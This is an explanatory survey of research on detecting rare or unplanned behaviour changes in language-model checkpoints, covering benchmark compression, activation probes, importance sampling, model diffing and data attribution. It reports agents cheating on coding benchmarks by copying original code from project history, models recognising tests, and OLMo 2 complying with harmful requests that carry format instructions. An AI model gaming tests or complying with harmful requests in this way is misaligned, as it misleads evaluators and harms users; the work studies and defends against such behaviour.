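Changing the measure made a bigger difference. For a test of hard mathematics problems, Heineman and colleagues replaced the share of exact answers with the loss per byte on the reference answer. The ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and agreement rose from roughly chance (51%) to 90%. The ratio improved on most of the 30 tests. Changing the measure requires no selection of items, so it is probably the safest of these methods for a developer to adopt.

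Dropping subtests is riskier for a developer who wants to detect unexpected changes. Suppose the last five checkpoints score 40, 40, 40, 50 and 50 on one subtest, and 50, 40, 40, 50 and 40 on another. The first looks like a lasting gain and the second like random fluctuation, but the noise formula gives both the same value because it doesn't depend on the order of the scores. A developer who filtered by the ratio might therefore drop the subtest on which the model had just improved.

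### What happens with stronger models?

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a few items. It used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. The methods could learn from all the results of some models, called source models, but had only 50 answers from each of the others, called targets. The researchers split the models at random in one experiment, and in the other used the weakest half as source models and the strongest 30% as targets. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

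The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods:

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 100 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
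| Anchor points, weighted score | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random items, corrected average | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, most of the improvement came from using the answers better rather than choosing better items. The regression in the second row learns from the source models how answers to 50 random items relate to the full score. It did slightly better than *tinyBenchmarks*, and searching 10,000 random sets for the best one reduced its error by only another 0.2 points.

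For stronger models, the same regression had an error about three times that of the plain average, and quadrupling the number of items barely reduced it. The regression had been fitted only to weaker models, and probably pulled its estimates towards their scores. The estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* was much more accurate than the regression, but it no longer beat the plain average, and with 200 items it was somewhat worse. Maia Polo and colleagues had found good results on newer models, but a newer model isn't necessarily stronger than all the older ones, so their test was easier.

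The corrected average was the only method that still beat random sampling on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It uses the source models to predict the new model's result on every item, then adjusts for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose the new model gets 60% on the sampled items, but was predicted to get 62% on those items and 58% on the rest. The sample was probably about four points too easy, so the estimate for the full test is about 56%. If the predictions are useless, the adjustment is close to zero on average and the method does about as well as a plain average. But its advantage over random sampling was only 13% for stronger models, and 2% with 200 items.

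Zhang and colleagues also state that a random sample with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models. Their averages don't quite support this, since the error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.7 points with only 50 items chosen by the best method. Doubling the random sample still makes up most of the difference, and it doesn't require results from any other model.

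A training run usually resembles the experiment with stronger models, because later checkpoints tend to be better than earlier ones. A developer of a small model can avoid the problem by fitting the method to finished models that are better than any checkpoint will be. The six runs that Hofmann and colleagues studied probably met this condition. A developer whose model may become the best in the world has no better models to fit the method to.

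More recent methods still depend on results from earlier models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does not require those models to have all answered the same questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts whole benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and uses disagreement between predictors as one sign that a prediction is unreliable. This warning would be useful to a developer, but predictors that learned from the same earlier models could all make the same mistake.

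### Differences that no past model showed

A small invented example shows how even a perfect fit to past results can fail. Three earlier models and a new checkpoint have answered six items:

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Addition | wrong | right | right | right |
| 2. Subtraction | wrong | right | right | right |
| 3. Spelling | wrong | right | right | wrong |
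| 4. Algebra | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 5. Geometry | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 6. Calendar dates | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

In the earlier models, items 1 to 3 always gave the same result, and so did items 4 to 6. Items 1 and 4, each with a weight of one half, therefore reproduce the earlier scores of 0%, 50% and 100% exactly. For the new checkpoint, these two items give an estimate of 100%, but the true score is 67%. Testing more models like A, B and C would only make the developer more confident that two items are enough, because those models would still always pass or fail spelling and addition together.

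If the developer had happened to choose items 3 and 6, the estimate would have been 0%. But real correlations are imperfect, and k-medoids selects the items that agree best with the rest of their group. If spelling had occasionally diverged from arithmetic in the past, the method would be less likely to choose the spelling item, even though such an item is more likely than most to reveal something new.

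The problem is worse for items on which all past models behaved the same way. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions. If other earlier models had also given none, a method that selects items by differences between models would have had no basis for keeping those questions.

These methods also aim to reproduce the average score on the full test, so even a perfect small set would hide any change too small to show in that average. A reasonable compromise is to measure frequently with adaptive items, and less often with a random sample and items for known risks. A developer who uses item response theory can also look for surprising individual answers. If a checkpoint fails several items on the same subject, and the formula gave it a 99% chance of answering each one correctly, the developer should test that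 subject further.

### Predicting results from activations

Many tests are slow because the model has to write out long solutions. A developer can save time without reducing the number of items by not generating the answers. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* describes a probe trained to predict, from the model's activations as it reads a question, whether the model would answer correctly.

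To prepare the probe, the researchers had a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model answer each training question eight times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a small network to predict this success rate from the activations in every layer. After that, a test needs only one pass per question.

| Version of the model | Preparation | Speed-up per test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoints | 8.4 hours | 16 times |
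| Trained to follow instructions | 38 hours | 61 times |
| Trained to reason at length | 115 hours | 232 times |

For pretraining checkpoints, the time per test fell from about 47 minutes to 3, so the time saved makes up for the preparation after about 12 tests. The gain is greatest for reasoning models because their answers are long.

The probe rated a question the model usually got right above one it usually got wrong with an average probability of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Predicting from the loss on the question gave 0.58. A probe trained at step 200,000 still scored 0.75 at the end of pretraining, so it went out of date more slowly than the fixed probe described in the first section. The probe's estimates of the total score also had a smaller error overall than those from a random 2% of the items, which would take about the same time over 50 tests. On MMLU, for example, the error was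 1.6 percentage points for the probe and 3.2 for the random sample.

The researchers also checked whether the probe would notice a damaged model. They added random noise to all the weights of one checkpoint and compared the true scores with the predicted ones:

| Checkpoint | True score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| With some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| With more noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

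The true score fell by about 20 points in total, but the predicted score fell by only six. The probe still ranked questions by how easy they were for the model almost as well as before, but its estimate of the overall score was far too high. The paper presents this as evidence that the probe can give early warning of substantial damage. It also suggests that a smaller drop would be easy to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

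The probe has a similar weakness to compressed benchmarks, although it learns from an earlier checkpoint of the same model instead of from other models. It has learned how activations relate to success in a model that works normally, and that relation may not hold after an unusual change. It also predicts only correctness, so it wouldn't reveal a new tendency to flatter users. But because each question takes so little time, a developer can test many more than if they had dropped items, which makes the set more likely to contain an affected example.

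### Selecting data to train on

Researchers have also developed many methods for selecting a coreset, a small part of a training set that trains a model almost as well as the whole. Some of the same techniques are used to select test items, including k-medoids, a classic coreset method. But Zhang and colleagues point out that training data should make the model better, whereas test data should give an unbiased estimate of how good it is.

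*Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) selects a coreset, a small subset of the training images, by comparing loss curves. The method records how the loss on each training image changes between checkpoints, and keeps the images whose changes have the highest correlation with changes in the average loss on validation images of the same class. On two standard image collections, models trained on these images usually did at least as well as models trained on coresets from other leading methods, and were never more than one percentage point behind.

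Images with a low or negative correlation are typically unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, so it makes sense to leave them out of training. Leaving them out of a probe set would be a very poor choice, because the remaining examples would all follow the aggregate loss, which the developer can already see. If the average loss falls mostly at the start, an example whose loss drops abruptly much later will have a low correlation with it and be left out, as will an example that gets worse while the average improves.

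A developer might also use the same calculation in reverse, to find examples whose loss curves depart from the average and add some of them to the probe set. The calculation needs only one loss value per example at each checkpoint. Nagaraj and colleagues did not test this use. The developer would first have to remove mislabelled examples, which would otherwise make up a large part of the selection.

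## Can one look for the change directly instead of waiting for a sample to contain it?

Developers who can name the behaviour they are worried about can draw most of their examples from inputs where it is likely, then correct for the imbalance. If they can't name it, they can compare two checkpoints and look for the largest differences. Both approaches can find rare changes with far fewer examples than a random sample needs, but what they find still depends on which inputs are chosen.

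### Drawing more where a change is likely

Suppose a new checkpoint gives harmful answers to 1,000 of a million logged requests, and a developer wants to estimate that number. A keyword filter flags 10,000 of the requests as risky, including 900 of the 1,000 that get harmful answers. The developer draws 500 requests at random from the flagged group and 500 from the other 990,000.

Each flagged request has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, so each affected request found in that group counts as 20. Each unflagged request has a 1 in 1,980 chance, so each affected request found among those counts as 1,980. On average, the developer finds 45 affected requests in the flagged group and about 0.05 in the rest, which gives an estimate of 900 + 100 = 1,000 affected requests. Without these weights, the developer would conclude that 4.5% of all requests were affected, 45 times the true share.

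Weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased, provided that every request has some chance of selection. When each input can have its own probability, statisticians call the method importance sampling:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in the original population, q(x) is its probability in the developer's draws, and f(x) is 1 if the input is affected and 0 otherwise.

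An unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate. The table shows the standard error of the estimated total for different ways of dividing 1,000 draws.

| Draws | Affected requests in the flagged group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random from all requests | – | 1,000 |
| 500 flagged, 500 others | 900 of 1,000 | 460 |
| 500 flagged, 500 others | 10 of 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 900 flagged, 100 others | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 |
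| 900 flagged, 100 others | 10 of 1,000 | 3,130 |

With only 10 affected requests in the flagged group, the filter is useless, because flagged requests are affected no more often than others. In the last row, about nine times in ten, the developer finds no affected request among the 100 unflagged requests drawn. The estimate is then about 10 on average, a hundredth of the true number. In the remaining cases, each affected request found among them adds 9,900 to the estimate. A wrong guess usually makes the estimate much too low, and the developer can't tell this from the sample. Even the good filter is no improvement if the developer draws only 100 unflagged requests.

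A wrong guess matters less if the developer only wants to find an affected example. With the good filter, 500 flagged requests are practically certain to include one, whereas a random sample of 1,000 misses them all 37% of the time. With the useless filter, the chance of a miss is also 37%, so the developer does no worse than with the random sample.

A second model can supply the guess about where to look. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's average loss from a small number of labelled questions. The best strategy is to draw each question with probability proportional to its expected loss, which the paper predicts with another model. A model with 7 billion weights could choose questions for one with 70 billion. The median error was 32% lower than with random questions. The method did badly in one case, where many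 of the labels were wrong. A mislabelled question that both models answer confidently has a large loss but a small chance of selection, so it probably has the same effect as an affected request outside the flagged group.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well such methods work for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words in random order. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's first choice for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was allowed only about 65,000 model calls. A random sample of that size has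 a 99% chance of containing no case of an output with a probability of one in ten million.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. One samples individual input tokens more often if the model's gradients suggest that those tokens favour the target token. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that jointly favour the target.

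The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations from n inputs. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token.

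If the true probability is p and the estimate is r, the penalty is

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average penalty for each method.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
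| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton point out that this is impossible if the model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen result, yet the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They therefore remain interested in methods that use activations.

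The penalties in the table are also lower than a developer could expect in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. They made the adjustment because many estimates were zero, for which the penalty is undefined. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), using a penalty that allows zeros and needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high.

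Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that divides a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a chance of one in a billion is the product of nine chances of one in ten. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies, and repeats until some produce the token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it did best on two of the three models and tied for best on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more, recombining activations did better because it erred towards overestimates. A developer who is mainly worried about missing a harmful behaviour may therefore prefer recombining activations, even though it is less accurate.

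All these experiments concern single tokens and artificial inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies complete answers to realistic requests. It estimates how often a model would answer harmfully if given the same request repeatedly. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

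To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

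Harmless-looking changes in wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had one model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. The rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer had the same meaning, but its estimated chance was 28%. A probe set with one wording per behaviour can therefore miss a behaviour that is common under another wording, however many answers the developer samples.

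The weights can become extreme for long answers, because each weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the tokens. If one model gives every token a 10% higher probability than another model does, its probability for a 100-token answer is nearly 14,000 times as high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, therefore train a copy of the model to produce the event more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

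Yang and colleagues warn of under-coverage, in which the altered model produces some forms of the event often but rarely produces others that the original model produces. The 100 affected requests outside the flagged group are an example of this problem. The researchers' training procedure monitors how evenly the weights are spread and adjusts when a few dominate. But if a form of the event never appears in the samples, its absence won't show in the observed weights.

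### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may also want to know whether a behaviour that has not appeared in a thousand test requests will appear in a hundred thousand real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request produces the behaviour, even if it is tiny. They extrapolate from the largest of these "elicitation probabilities".

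For each request with elicitation probability p, they compute a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

In many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability p of one in a million for the top 1% of requests and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. It reaches 6.1 for the top request in 10,000 and 4.1 for the top request in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. Among 100,000 requests, a developer could thus expect one that fails about once in 60 attempts, although the thousand test requests may have produced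 no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They used a sample of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

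The method also worked fairly well for other behaviours. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. They note that multiple-choice answers may not match what the model would do in an open-ended situation.

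A forecast based on ten requests depends heavily on which requests are in the test set. It also assumes that later requests come from the same source, so it can't account for a new kind of request or an attacker who adapts. During training, a developer could repeat the measurement at every checkpoint and might notice the highest probabilities rising before the model gives any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues suggested similar monitoring for deployed models but did not test it during training.

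### Describing how two models' answers differ

Importance sampling and forecasting both require the developer to specify a behaviour. Model diffing is a group of methods that compare two models to find differences nobody has specified. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods that need only the models' answers. Each model answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

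In the first method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The second method passes all the answers through a separate model and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each of that model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The method then selects the features that appear more often in one model's answers than in the other's and turns them into hypotheses.

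A language model checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described difference appears in either direction. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

Kempf and colleagues applied both methods to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. They confirmed these changes by searching the answers for the relevant symbols.

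In a comparison of ordinary releases, nobody knows how many differences the methods missed. To test for misses, researchers plant a difference: they fine-tune a copy of a model to behave in a particular way, then check whether a method finds that behaviour without being told about it. Kempf and colleagues did this with two models:

- **Risky financial advice.** A Qwen model fine-tuned on such advice had also become harmful more generally, a case of emergent misalignment. Both methods found the harmful advice. The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 new prompts. The method based on reading answers also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, at 68 tokens on average compared with 496.
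- **A hidden assumption about gender.** A Gemma model had learned to assume that its user was female. Neither method found this. Both instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

Kempf and colleagues looked into the second result and found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to the test prompts. Few WildChat prompts were relevant to the assumption, and even on those it showed rarely and inconsistently. Methods that use only the answers can't find a difference that doesn't appear in them. The researchers think a method with access to the model's activations might have found the assumption.

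They also caution that their evaluation covers only the hypotheses a method produces, so it can't count missed differences, and that the results depend on the prompts. General conversations may not reveal a change in a specialised field. A change that appears on one prompt in a thousand would affect about one of the 1,000 pairs, and a single pair can't form a group. Planting differences can reveal such misses, but two planted behaviours are far too few to estimate how often misses occur.

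### Comparing internal features

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to several models or checkpoints at once. It represents the activations of all of them with one list of features, so a researcher can check which features they share. If x_c is the activation of checkpoint c on some token, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c · x_c + b)

reconstruction of x_c = D_c · f + b_c

The list f contains the strength of every feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint c has its own tables of weights, E_c and D_c. The crosscoder learns to reconstruct all the activations accurately with few active features. Suppose a feature has length 3 in a later checkpoint's table D and length 1 in an earlier checkpoint's. Its relative strength in the later checkpoint is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a value near 1 indicates one that is almost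 specific to the later checkpoint.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow the pretraining of three open models, each with about a billion weights. They first used accuracy on a grammar test and the similarity of activations to choose checkpoints between which the models had changed a lot. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. OLMo's accuracy mostly stopped improving after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Test scores alone would not have revealed those later internal changes, which may not have affected the model's behaviour.

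To find the features that the models used for grammar, the researchers took sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject and estimated how much removing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided each feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all the compared checkpoints. The table shows four features from Pythia.

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
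|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features often respond to particular word fragments, and later ones to more general grammatical categories. Loss curves, as in the POLCA experiments described earlier, can show when the model's performance on a group of examples changes, and crosscoders can show which internal features changed at the same time.

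This analysis needs two samples. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens of text similar to the model's training data, which determined the features it could learn. They then used the grammar sentences to choose which of the crosscoder's roughly 16,000 features to examine. They would have missed a feature that mattered only for arithmetic, even if the crosscoder had learned it.

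Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models, including models with different architectures, without choosing a task. A standard crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because these help to reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and used them to reconstruct only that model's activations.

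To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were specific to one of two simulated models. The version with reserved features recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as specific. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where a miss is worse than a false alarm. All versions learned the specific concepts later than the shared ones.

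In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. In another comparison, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening or weakening such features changed the models' answers in the expected way, which is good evidence that the features affect behaviour. The training sample was again large, with 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats.

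Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, but did not test, that a comparison of this kind could have revealed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before its release. They also report that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned during training to recognise tests. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their features, so a crosscoder's bias towards shared features is probably a bigger problem when comparing checkpoints than when comparing Llama and Qwen.

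### Actions that one group takes more often

Models that work as agents produce long records of actions, such as searching files or running programs. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that helps people decide which actions to read. A language model summarises each action in general terms, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. For each group of records, such as those of one model, it computes

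difference at a point = density of this group − average density of the other groups

It then suggests actions from areas of the map where this difference is large, and spreads them out so that they are not all alike.

Zhong and colleagues used this tool to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the organisers removed from a project. The organisers had left the project's history in place, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, often looked up the original code there and copied it. After the organisers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

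The researchers also checked whether the tool would lead them to problems that others had already found. The table shows how many actions a person would have to read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of cheating.

| Test | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0, copying from the project's history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, cheating on unsolvable tasks | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, looking up future repairs | 3 | 29 |

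In the SWE-bench case, only 79 of about 4,000 actions involved the project's history. When Zhong and colleagues showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, it classified the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it the report describing the flaw. A list of the most distinctive actions can therefore help even when an automatic judge is available, because the judge may miss a flaw that has not been described to it.

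Hodoscope needs a comparison group in which the behaviour is less common. If all the models cheat equally often, the densities cancel. A behaviour that occurs in a single record may also be too rare to form a visible cluster. Hodoscope does not choose the actions it suggests at random, so the share of them that involve cheating does not show how common cheating is overall. Zhong and colleagues compared different models and different tasks. A developer could compare two checkpoints on the same tasks, but the tasks would still have to give the model an opportunity to misbehave.

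### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) follows one unplanned change from its discovery to its source in the training data. The model, OLMo 2 7B, had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the training on preferred and rejected responses described earlier. Its developers published checkpoints from before and after DPO. Both refused plain harmful requests, but the later checkpoint often complied if the request also contained an instruction about format.

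One example is a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Without a length limit, neither checkpoint complied in any of 100 attempts. With a 50-word limit, the earlier checkpoint still always refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time. Harmful responses also rose sharply across 120 prompts of this type from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

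The researchers then built an activation probe for this behaviour. Instead of a trained classifier, it was a single direction in the space of the model's activations:

1. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 on which only the later checkpoint complied, and only with the added instructions.
2. For each of the 150, they ran both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful response.
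3. They averaged the 150 differences to get the direction of the probe.

Adding this direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations made that checkpoint comply with harmful requests too, but again only when the requests included a formatting instruction. This suggests that the direction captured the specific change in behaviour and not just harmful content.

To find the source, they did the same kind of subtraction for each of the roughly 378,000 response pairs used in DPO, taking the activations for the preferred response minus those for the rejected one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request, often one with detailed style instructions, and the rejected response refused. GPT-4o had produced the preference labels by grading responses from 20 different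 models.

Goodfire tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating DPO from the earlier checkpoint. The reductions are relative to a model retrained on the original data.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with responses from four of the 20 models | 84% |

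Removing 30,000 pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or following instructions, though it slightly increased needless refusals. Swapping the labels slightly reduced mathematics scores. These retraining experiments are stronger evidence than the ranking alone, because they show that the selected pairs contributed to the behaviour.

Goodfire compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the data, one based on gradients and one on a language model's judgement of toxicity. Both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed only a few thousand pairs, but the probe did best when it removed 30,000. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole data set, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

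Researchers first noticed the behaviour in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many harmful requests had the same unusual format, and then used the probe to trace it to its source. They later tried to find such changes without knowing what to look for. They took random prompts from that collection, computed the difference in activations between the two checkpoints' responses, and compared it with the differences for random training pairs. Clustering the results showed that the later checkpoint complied with more harmful requests and had also changed in harmless ways, such as giving longer greetings. Only some prompts in the harmful clusters had formatting instructions, and Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have identified the specific pattern.

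A probe set of plain harmful requests would have shown refusals at both checkpoints, however large it was. Adding a length limit to each request would have exposed the change, but a developer would have needed a reason to try it. A collection of real conversations provided that reason, because some users had already included length limits in their requests.
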